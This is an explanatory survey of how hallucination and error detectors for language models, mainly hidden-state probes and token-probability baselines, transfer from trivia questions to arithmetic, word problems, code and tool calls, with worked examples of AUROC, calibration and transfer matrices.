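# Do error detectors trained on trivia questions work on reasoning, code and agent actions?

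## What an error detector is and how transfer is measured

An error detector is any method that gives a language model's output, or a question put to it, a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking every answer by hand is expensive. With a usable score, an application can hold back the riskiest answers, pass them to a person, or look up sources first. Researchers have built most detectors on short factual questions, which a program can grade, and then proposed them as monitors for mathematics, code, long documents and agents (models that act by calling outside software). The meaning of "wrong" differs somewhat across these tasks.

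*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. One question is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", and the answer is Egypt. A program marks answers by comparing strings, but the rule varies between papers. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires an exact match, while *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) accepts any answer that contains the right string. The answer "It was in Egypt" is therefore an error under the first rule but correct under the second.

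Solving a math word problem takes a chain of steps. In one problem from the GSM8K dataset, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them evenly among 16 people, so each gets 96 / 16 = 6. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. Cobbe and colleagues label a solution "correct" if its final number is right, and they acknowledge that this includes solutions that reach the number through bad reasoning.

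For code, the usual small benchmark is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem describes a function to write and comes with tests, 7.7 on average. A function counts as correct if it passes all of them, even if it has a bug they miss. For example, a function meant to return the largest even number in a list could crash on an empty list and still count as correct if no test uses an empty list.

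The last example is a tool call. In an item from the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, documented in EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, a user asks for the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5. The model should call `calculate_triangle_area` with those two values, and the benchmark checks the parsed structure of the call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool-call failures into six kinds, from output that no program can parse to a plausible but wrong value, such as a height of 50 in this example. Ordinary software checks would not catch that error, because the tool and data type are right.

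### What detectors read

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, groups detectors by how much access to the model they need.

Some error detectors need only the model's text output. The crudest asks the model how confident it is. Others ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. For example, if a model is asked five times which country El Alamein is in and answers Egypt, Libya, Egypt, Tunisia and Egypt, the disagreement suggests its answer is unreliable. These methods work on any model behind a commercial interface, though repeated sampling multiplies the cost.

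Other detectors use token probabilities. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one. For an answer of T tokens, the standard summary is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6 and the perplexity is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Higher perplexity means lower confidence, so it can serve as an error score without any training. A score of this kind is the *token-probability baseline*. Its known weakness is that a token can be improbable because the model had several ways to phrase the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and measuring the spread over the groups, but it takes more compute.

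The remaining detectors read *hidden states*. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of internal activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Reading these vectors requires access to the model's weights, but the model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) feeds finished answers to a separate "observer" model and reads the observer's hidden states, so the method also works for monitoring closed models.

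### How a probe is built

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built about the simplest one possible. They put TriviaQA questions to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question. Then they let the model answer, marked the answer, and sorted the saved hidden states into two piles, right and wrong. The average of each pile is a point in activation space, and the *correctness direction* runs from one point to the other:

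w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

To score a new hidden state h, they project it on w, measuring from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

For example, if each hidden state has two numbers, the correct average might be (4, 2) and the incorrect average (1, −2). Their difference is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is m = (2.5, 0). A new state (2, 3) scores (−0.5 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 2.1, well on the correct side. The error score is the negative of this, −2.1.

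The method needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. They chose the layer using a separate batch of 10,000 trivia questions, and the best was layer 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these cases are easy to detect because they lie at the far negative end of the direction. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions, which matters when comparing the two sets of results.

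The common alternative is logistic regression, which outputs a number between 0 and 1:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In logistic regression, an optimiser adjusts w and b until the outputs fit the training labels as closely as possible. Difference-of-means uses only the two averages, whereas logistic regression can give little weight to a coordinate that varies widely for unrelated reasons. This extra freedom also makes it easier to overfit. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled responses and up to 5,120 numbers per hidden state, and their probe memorised the training set until they compressed each state to 512 numbers.

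### Before the answer and after it

The probe in *No Answer Needed* uses the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, before the model writes anything. Other probes read a hidden state at the end of the finished answer and judge whether that answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call the probability that the model will answer a question correctly P(IK), for "I know", and the probability that a particular answer is correct P(True). Mrykhin and Malykh call the corresponding reading positions "to-be-generated" and "second-last-token". Many papers report only one of these two kinds of prediction and call it hallucination detection.

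The difference matters most for long outputs. For the El Alamein question, the model has either learned the fact or not, and a detector can largely predict which from the question, but for Beth's cookies, a before-answer detector has to predict an error in a step the model hasn't written yet. If the model samples its answers randomly, it can also answer the same question correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, so a before-answer detector can at best predict the fraction that are correct. An after-answer detector can give those answers different scores, but it can't save the compute used to write them.

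Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote that a before-answer score may reflect how hard the question is for anyone, rather than whether this model can answer it.

### Ranking: AUROC

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. Five answers are enough to compute it by hand:

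| Answer | Truth | Error score | Same score ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | right | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| D | right | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| E | right | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Pairing each wrong answer (A and C) with each right one (B, D and E) makes six pairs. The detector ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but below B. It gets five of the six pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

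The position at which a probe reads the model affects its score on this measure. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained probes on clean Hindi or clean English questions and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two, reading both before and after the answer in three models. The after-answer probe scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.06. But Mrykhin and Malykh improved a before-answer probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, and it then beat an ordinary after-answer probe in eight of nine comparisons. Comparing a before-answer figure from one paper with an after-answer figure from another therefore doesn't show which position is better.

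### Probabilities, thresholds and base rates

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten, as in the last column, leaves it at 0.83. An application usually also needs a *threshold* to decide which answers to act on. At a threshold of 0.5, the original scores flag A and B, one real error and one false alarm, while the divided scores flag nothing.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed error rates. If a detector is well calibrated, about 30% of the answers it scores around 0.3 should be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal groups and averaging the gap between prediction and frequency. The *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and ranking, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.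 Lower is better. The original five scores have a Brier score of 0.166, while the divided ones have 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

Real detectors can still rank answers well on a new kind of question when their old threshold no longer works. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied a direction learned from trivia to questions about which country a city is in. For the model Ministral 8B, its AUROC was 0.840. With the threshold also carried over from trivia, its accuracy was 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and threshold learned from the city questions. The pattern of results suggests that the accuracy figures weight right and wrong answers equally. If so, a detector that gave every answer the same verdict would also score 0.500.

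One reason for such failures is the *base rate*, the share of outputs in a domain that are wrong. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found that it ranged from 6.2% to 71.5% for a single model, Gemma 3 4B, across nine collections of medical questions. Rathmayr and colleagues saw the effect of different base rates on their own probe. The default threshold of 0.5 was nearly the best one across all their test data, where 34.9% of responses contained unsupported content. But on responses from two stronger generators with error rates near 10%, F1 (a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided) fell to about 0.40 at that threshold, from as much as 0.76 overall. Some of that drop would happen with any detector, because false alarms lower F1 more when errors are rare.

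The usual fix is recalibration, which uses labelled data to fit a curve from raw scores to probabilities. That data needs to come from the new domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined 448 transfers of "judges", language models that assess other outputs. It found a mean Brier score of 0.414 and that calibration drifted independently of ranking. A correction fitted on the old domain did harm on average, while one fitted on labelled answers from the new domain helped.

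### What to compare a transferred detector with

*Transfer* is how well a detector trained only in a source domain, such as trivia, performs in a target domain, such as code. A transfer AUROC of 0.60 is hard to interpret without a baseline for comparison.

A detector with no signal scores 0.5 on average, but on a small test its score can differ from that by chance. Some of the medical collections of Jafar and colleagues have 8 wrong answers among the 130 in the test set. On a test set like that, the score of a detector with no signal has a standard error of about 0.11, so it will quite often be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and occasionally 0.7.

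The token-probability baseline is a harder test, because the model produces these probabilities along with the answer and they need no labels in any domain. Roy and colleagues found that on 500 TriviaQA questions it beat hidden-state probes in all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters; for Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.752 and the probes scored 0.671. On tool calls, probes do better. Yeats and colleagues report probes mostly above 0.80 and a perplexity average of 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, averaging over all their tasks on Llama 3.2 3B, found the three families almost level (0.661 for text, 0.665 for token probabilities, 0.659 for hidden states), but individual hidden-state methods varied far more, from 0.567 to 0.755. Access to hidden states therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector. A probe that transfers at 0.65 where perplexity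 gets 0.70 is of little use unless someone needs the score before the answer exists, when there are no answer-token probabilities to use.

The last comparison is with an *in-domain detector*, which is the same kind of detector trained on labelled examples from the target. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) argued for this comparison in language processing generally, in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. Researchers had mostly measured the drop from source performance, which can have two causes. If a detector gets 0.80 on trivia and 0.60 on word problems, it may have transferred badly, or errors in word problems may just be harder to detect. If an in-domain detector also gets 0.60 on word problems, the errors are probably harder to detect.

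A convenient summary is the *recovered share*:

recovered share = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (in-domain AUROC − 0.5)

Averages from Jafar and colleagues show why it is worth computing the recovered share, which is the fraction of a probe's AUROC above 0.5 that remains after transfer. Moving a probe from one medical collection to another lowered AUROC by 0.066, from 0.624 to 0.558. Moving one between reading-comprehension datasets lowered it by 0.050, from 0.759 to 0.709. The drops are similar, but the recovered shares are 47% and 81% because the medical probes started much closer to chance.

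The ratio breaks down when the in-domain detector is poor. On iCliniq, a collection with 8 test errors, a probe trained on the other eight collections reached 0.833 and the in-domain probe reached 0.479, which makes the recovered share about −16. A detector trained on plentiful data from elsewhere can beat an in-domain detector that had few local errors to learn from, so the in-domain score is a reference point, not an upper limit. Shares slightly above 1 also occur. Singh's Hindi-trained probes did marginally better on Hinglish, on average, than probes trained on Hinglish. However, Singh made the Hinglish questions by swapping English words into the same Hindi items, so the training and test sets shared their facts, which probably makes transfer look better than it is.

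### Three kinds of shift

Domains can differ in their inputs, in how often errors occur, or in how features relate to errors. Each needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is present.

When the inputs change, hidden states can fall in regions that the training data never covered. Hinglish is a mild change because the facts are familiar and only the mixture of words is new. A forty-line program is a drastic change for a probe trained on questions that average 14 words. The probe's direction may still separate right from wrong in these new regions, but we can't confirm this from the source data.

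A change in base rate alone is the least harmful kind of shift. If the detector scores right and wrong answers as it did before and there are just fewer wrong ones, AUROC doesn't change. Only the probabilities need correcting, by multiplying the predicted odds of error by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For a detector calibrated at 35% errors and moved to a domain with 10%, a score of 0.5 should become about 0.17. Kadavath and colleagues, who ran the first experiment to take a detector from trivia to code, found that it had some ability to rank answers but was poorly calibrated. A change in base rate would produce roughly this result, though it can't have been the only shift.

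Detectors fail when the relation between features and error changes. A *shortcut* is a feature that goes with correctness in the training data but not elsewhere, and length is the one most often suspected. Rathmayr and colleagues tested response length alone as an error score. Its AUROC was 0.712 on question answering, comparable to a modest detector, but near chance on summaries (0.515) and on text generated from data tables (0.482). A probe that relied on length in the first task would lose that signal in the other two. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted above chance whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. To correct for this, the study regressed each of the 2,560 hidden-state coordinates on prompt length and trained a second probe on the residuals.

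The relation between a hidden-state coordinate and error can also reverse. Jafar and colleagues selected the 250 coordinates that separated right from wrong answers most strongly and consistently across eight medical collections, ignoring sign. Only 10.7% of them had the same sign in all eight. Some of the reversals must be noise, because several collections contain few errors. But a coordinate that indicates error in one collection and success in another will push a transferred probe's performance towards chance or below it, and changing the threshold won't fix that. A detector trained in the new domain can still do well on the same hidden states because it can learn the new sign.

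## Detectors trained only on trivia, tested on arithmetic, word problems and code

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a detector on trivia alone and then test it on mathematics or code. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with private models at the AI company Anthropic, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did it in 2025 with open models. Both detectors give a score based only on the question, before the model answers. Both transferred well to simple arithmetic and poorly to word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and mathematical correctness may be separate things inside a model, but their data don't fully support this.

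### A model fine-tuned to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter model an extra output head that predicts the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. To get labels, they sampled 30 answers from the model for each TriviaQA question. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know", so the head learned to predict the fraction of correct answers. This fraction doesn't always measure knowledge, because a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

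They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. Unlike training a probe, this could change the hidden states as well as how the head reads them.

They then tested it on four other tasks. The arithmetic questions were generated problems such as "What is 7,781 minus 5,071?". For code, the model was given the start of a Python file from GitHub, up to a function's name and description, and had to write a function that passed the tests. In LAMBADA, the model filled in a missing word in a story passage. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer. A question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

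For comparison, they trained another detector on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA together. GSM8K was in neither training set.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Recovered share | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | – | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 88% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 49% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
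| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 49% | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 30% | 0.431 | 0.108 |

The four-task detector was not trained on GSM8K, so its 0.752 there is itself a transfer result and an early sign that mixed training data helps. If a detector trained on GSM8K scored higher, the recovered share for GSM8K would be below 49%.

The trivia detector was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions. Arithmetic is probably easier for detectors because much of a question's difficulty can be predicted from the operation and the size of the numbers. The four-task detector's near-perfect score of 0.987 fits this explanation.

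The code result is weaker. An AUROC of 0.687 is better than chance, but the detector would miss many wrong programs. Measuring how much repeated samples vary needs no training, but on HumanEval this method's AUROC fell as models grew, because larger models wrote more varied programs that were all correct.

The trained detector's AUROC on arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA generally rose with model size, across models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Only the largest model was tested on GSM8K, which was too hard for the others.

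### Poor calibration away from trivia

The detector's scores were well calibrated on trivia but mostly too low elsewhere. LAMBADA was the worst case, with low scores for nearly every passage and a Brier score of 0.431. For comparison, if a model could fill in the missing word for 70% of passages and its detector gave every passage a 0.3 chance, the Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37. Training on all four tasks lowered the LAMBADA Brier score to 0.108.

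Kadavath and colleagues warn that the seemingly good Brier score of 0.200 on GSM8K is misleading. The model failed most of the problems, so low scores were usually right even if the detector couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The trivia-only detector was underconfident on these problems and the four-task detector was overconfident, so more varied training data reversed the miscalibration but didn't remove it. A threshold set on trivia would have needed changing for every task in the table.

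### What the fine-tuned detector had learned

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the scores only tracked general difficulty by using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained a detector for each model and compared the detectors' scores on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. On the questions only A got right, the average score was 0.463 from A's detector and 0.409 from B's. On the questions only B got right, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. Each detector therefore carried some information about its own model, but the gaps were small, around 0.06.

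If much of what the detector learned is how obscure a trivia question is, this will help it little on a word problem, where the question supplies all the facts.

Another experiment suggests that the trivia detector did respond to the content of word problems. The researchers added part of the worked solution to GSM8K questions as a hint. For example, the hint for a problem about how many points a school class still needs for a trip begins by working out one pupil's total. The detector's score tended to rise as the hint revealed more of the solution, though less consistently than the four-task detector's. The researchers tested misleading hints only on the four-task detector. It gave lower scores to hints that led to a wrong answer, though not as low as it should have, and hints taken from other problems also lowered its scores.

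### A trivia direction in six open models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left the models unchanged and used the difference-of-means direction. Each model gave a single answer, without random sampling. They built three factual test sets from public tables: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won gold in a given Olympic event. They also included GSM8K and about 6,000 arithmetic problems, from "What is 5 plus 2?" to three-digit multiplications.

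They compared the direction with two methods that don't use hidden states. One asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The other feeds the question to a separate OpenAI embedding model, which turns it into 3,072 numbers, and trains logistic regression on those with the same trivia labels. This text-embedding detector can learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong, but it has no access to what happens inside the model. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models:

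| Test set | Correctness direction | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| City to country | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The direction scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on sums, depending on the model, and between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K. Among the six models, its score for Llama 3.3 70B was the highest on trivia (0.826) and the lowest on GSM8K (0.499).

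The text-embedding column shows when the hidden states add anything. They add a great deal on cities and sums but nothing on GSM8K, where the text-embedding detector beat the direction in four of the six models and both were poor. In one large exception to the direction's lead on sums, Llama 3.3 70B's own stated confidence reached 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction.

The same comparison shows the risk of choosing a detector by its score on the source task, because the method that did best on TriviaQA transferred worst. The text-embedding detector did better than the direction on trivia in five of the six models. A version that used boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression did better still, averaging 0.86, but it fell to 0.57 on birth years. It had presumably learned patterns in the wording of trivia questions that don't hold elsewhere.

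The score on GSM8K word problems stayed near chance however many trivia questions went into training. The score on simple arithmetic reached a high level, but levelled off only after more training questions than on any other test set.

A detector that only counts the words in a question can score higher than 0.56. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) included one as a baseline in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, where they trained before-answer detectors on mathematics and code. It scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on GSM8K for two Qwen2.5-Math models. These models differ from those in the trivia experiment, and the baseline was trained on GSM8K labels, but it only had to learn that longer problems are harder.

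### How much of the failure is a failure to transfer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a direction on GSM8K itself. They report the accuracy of a classifier built from each direction, with the threshold taken from the training data:

| Model | GSM8K problems solved | Accuracy, trivia-trained | Accuracy, GSM8K-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 0.500 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 0.500 | 0.671 |
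| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0% | 0.501 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44.3% | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7% | 0.503 | 0.659 |
| Ministral 8B | 14.8% | 0.502 | 0.671 |

These accuracy figures appear to weight right and wrong answers equally, and they make the trivia direction look worse than it is. As with Ministral 8B on the city questions, an accuracy of 0.500 points to a problem with the threshold, and the direction can still rank answers somewhat better than chance. For example, Qwen's trivia direction had an accuracy of 0.501 on GSM8K but an AUROC of 0.601.

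To compare rankings, we need the AUROC of the GSM8K-trained direction. The accuracies allow an estimate. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width, a balanced accuracy of a corresponds to

AUROC = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(a) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracies of 0.654 to 0.671 then give AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73. Lugoloobi and colleagues put the paper's GSM8K results at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. That is above what the trivia direction achieved, so they are presumably describing the GSM8K-trained one.

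If we take 0.70 as a compromise for the in-domain AUROC on GSM8K, the recovered share is (0.557 − 0.5) / (0.70 − 0.5), or about 29%. The average AUROC fell by 0.22 between TriviaQA and GSM8K. On this estimate, about 0.08 of the fall arises because GSM8K errors are harder to predict even with the right training data, and the other 0.14 because the detectors fail to transfer. The poor in-domain result therefore probably explains less than half of the drop.

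### Choosing another layer

The researchers used trivia to choose the layer as well, which put the trivia direction at a further disadvantage on GSM8K. They also report the AUROC at the best layer for each test set, apparently using the same trivia-trained directions.

| Model | Layer chosen on trivia | GSM8K AUROC | Best layer for GSM8K | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.537 | 12 | 0.548 |
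| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.499 | 32 | 0.625 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.602 | 20 | 0.678 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.554 | 12 | 0.642 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.579 | 18 | 0.592 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.574 | 2 | 0.637 |

The average rises from 0.56 to 0.62. Picking the best of 14 to 20 layers on the test data inflates the result a little, which could explain the gains of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral. The gain of 0.126 in Llama 3.3 70B is too large to explain this way, because that model's results varied by only about 0.015 between subsets of the data.

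According to the paper, the layer chosen on trivia performs very close to the best layer for each dataset. This is true for cities, except in Llama 3.1 8B, but not for mathematics in the 70B model, where the chosen layer, 76, is almost at the output. Moving the direction to layer 32 also raised its AUROC on simple sums, from 0.835 to 0.979. The choice of layer 76 therefore partly explains why the largest model appeared to have no transferable signal for word problems.

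Some of the gains are suspect. Ministral's best layer is 2 of 36, where the model has done very little processing. A direction that works there is more likely to pick up something simple about the text, such as its length, than the model's estimate of its own ability. Qwen's improvement is more interesting because, among the layers tested, layer 20 is next to the one chosen on trivia, and 0.678 is close to the estimate for a direction trained on GSM8K.

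Choosing the layer this way requires labelled word problems, and anyone who has those could train the detector on them directly. But choosing among a few layers requires far fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights.

### Is mathematics the dividing line?

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results, the trivia direction predicted errors on simple sums better than it predicted errors on trivia. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that a model may represent success at recalling facts and success at arithmetic along separate, possibly orthogonal, directions.

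Detectors also fail on tasks that involve no mathematics, so the difference between facts and mathematics doesn't explain which targets are hard. LAMBADA requires no calculation, but the detector of Kadavath and colleagues did slightly worse on it than on GSM8K, 0.606 against 0.624. Among the open models, Qwen's trivia direction scored 0.586 on Olympic medals, below its 0.601 on word problems.

Most of the directions learned on the smaller datasets were nearly orthogonal to one another, including the factual ones, so orthogonality is not specific to mathematics.

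Another difficulty is that the GSM8K prompts led the models to answer without working through the problems. Each prompt opened with three solved examples that gave only the final number. In one, the question is how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and the answer is just "10". The models copied this format, which is why they solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% when Lugoloobi and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 36% without doing so. DeepSeek R1 Distill, which is trained to reason at length before answering, got the same prompt as the others.

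In this experiment, a "correct" word problem is one that the model solved without writing out its steps, or guessed correctly. Predicting this is reasonable, but few people would use a model this way on multi-step problems. A detector that fails here might do better or worse when the model can write out its steps.

Two results suggest that having the model write out its reasoning wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. The 52-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning, but its trivia-trained detector still scored only 0.624 on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained before-answer probes on GSM8K itself, for models that wrote out their reasoning, and these probes scored between 0.63 and 0.77, so even a detector with the right training data has trouble predicting from the question which problems the model will get wrong.

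The same study provides the best evidence that probes can detect something specific to mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K. The probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 in six of seven model configurations, well above the trivia directions' 0.50 to 0.60, but only 0.515 in the seventh, a DeepSeek reasoning model. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which studies probes that follow a model's hidden states through its reasoning, also found that transfer between mathematics datasets is harder than prediction within one.

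*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) adds that how well such a transfer works depends on how well a simpler probe, read at a single point, already performs.

Probes trained on one kind of mathematics therefore seem to learn something useful for another kind that probes trained on trivia don't. But the two studies used different models, prompts and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the subject matter. Finding out would require training one probe on trivia and another on MATH, in the same model with the same prompts, and testing both on GSM8K.

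Training on trivia may teach a detector to recognise questions about things the model has rarely seen, which would explain most of the results. Questions about obscure cities are of this kind, and perhaps so are questions about the product of two large numbers. A LAMBADA passage or a word problem contains the information the model needs, and the error comes from how the model uses it. The explanation fits the Olympic medal questions less well, since they test recall, but even directions trained on those questions reached accuracies of only 0.64 to 0.78 on them. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

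### Newer models

All six open models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the 52-billion-parameter model is older still. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a more recent reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, but didn't test transfer from trivia. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the average AUROC of probes trained on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64, which suggests that before-answer detection may get harder as models reason for longer.

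Most of that fall comes from AIME, a competition set with only 30 test questions. The model got just one or two of them wrong at high effort, and an AUROC based on so few errors is mostly noise. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the probe did as well at high effort (0.855) as at low (0.848). On GSM8K, its AUROC dropped from 0.767 to 0.680, with about 74 wrong answers in the test set at high effort. Longer reasoning may therefore make errors on word problems harder to predict from the question, but the evidence for a general decline is weak.

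## Training on each task and testing on every other

The trivia experiments trained detectors only on trivia, so they can't show whether trivia is an unusually poor training set or whether detectors get worse whenever the task changes. To test this, researchers train one detector on each of several datasets and test every detector on every dataset. They put the scores in a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal contains the in-domain scores, and the other cells contain the transfer scores. Comparing scores within a column shows whether a dataset's errors are hard for every detector to catch or only for those trained on other datasets.

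### Ten tasks and four models

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later studies. The researchers used ten datasets and two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. The models answered in their own words, without random sampling, and the researchers left out refusals.

Their detector is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the *exact answer token*, the part of a response that makes it right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that part is "Hartford". For Mistral-7b-instruct, probing there instead of at the last token of the response raised in-domain AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on Math, a set of short word problems. But someone has to find the exact answer token first, and a forty-line program has no obvious equivalent. For open-ended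 questions, the researchers often had to prompt a language model to extract the answer, and they dropped responses where this failed.

These are the in-domain scores for Mistral-7b-instruct, next to a token-probability baseline. The baseline is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| Dataset | Task | In-domain probe | Baseline |
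|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine several facts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | which actor played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Winobias | who a pronoun refers to, with gender stereotypes | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | short word problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
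| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA with context | the same questions plus Wikipedia text | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with context | search queries plus Wikipedia text | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Every probe trained and tested on the same task beats the baseline, so errors on all ten tasks are detectable with the right training data. If a probe trained on one task does badly on another, that doesn't mean the second task's errors are undetectable.

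The design also helps transfer somewhat. For each test set, Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token that worked best on that set, which requires labelled answers from it, and then trained probes on the other datasets at that position. Judging by the trivia directions on GSM8K, this may add a few hundredths of AUROC.

### What remains after subtracting the baseline

Most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, but when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score on the same test set, few of the transferred probes came out ahead. For example, a probe from another task that scored 0.70 on Math would be well above chance but 0.01 below the lowest answer logit, which scores 0.71 without any training. The researchers conclude that a universal truth signal probably doesn't explain the transfer, and that past evidence for one may be overstated.

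This argument is decisive for anyone choosing a monitor, but weaker as evidence about what the probes detect. Comparing AUROCs can't show that a transferred probe only picks up the model's confidence, because two detectors can both score 0.71 and catch different errors. To show that, one would have to combine the probe with the baseline and find no improvement, or test it on answers with similar token probabilities.

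Some transfer remained after subtracting the baseline. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which Orgad and colleagues group as common-sense reasoning. They infer that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness. The baseline is close to chance in the common-sense group, though, so probes there can beat it with a much lower score. An AUROC of 0.60 would count as a gain on Winogrande but a clear failure on IMDB. The tasks within a group also have similar answer formats, which may explain part of the transfer. The factual questions mostly ask for a name, and in Winobias and Winogrande the model picks which of two candidates in the sentence a pronoun refers to.

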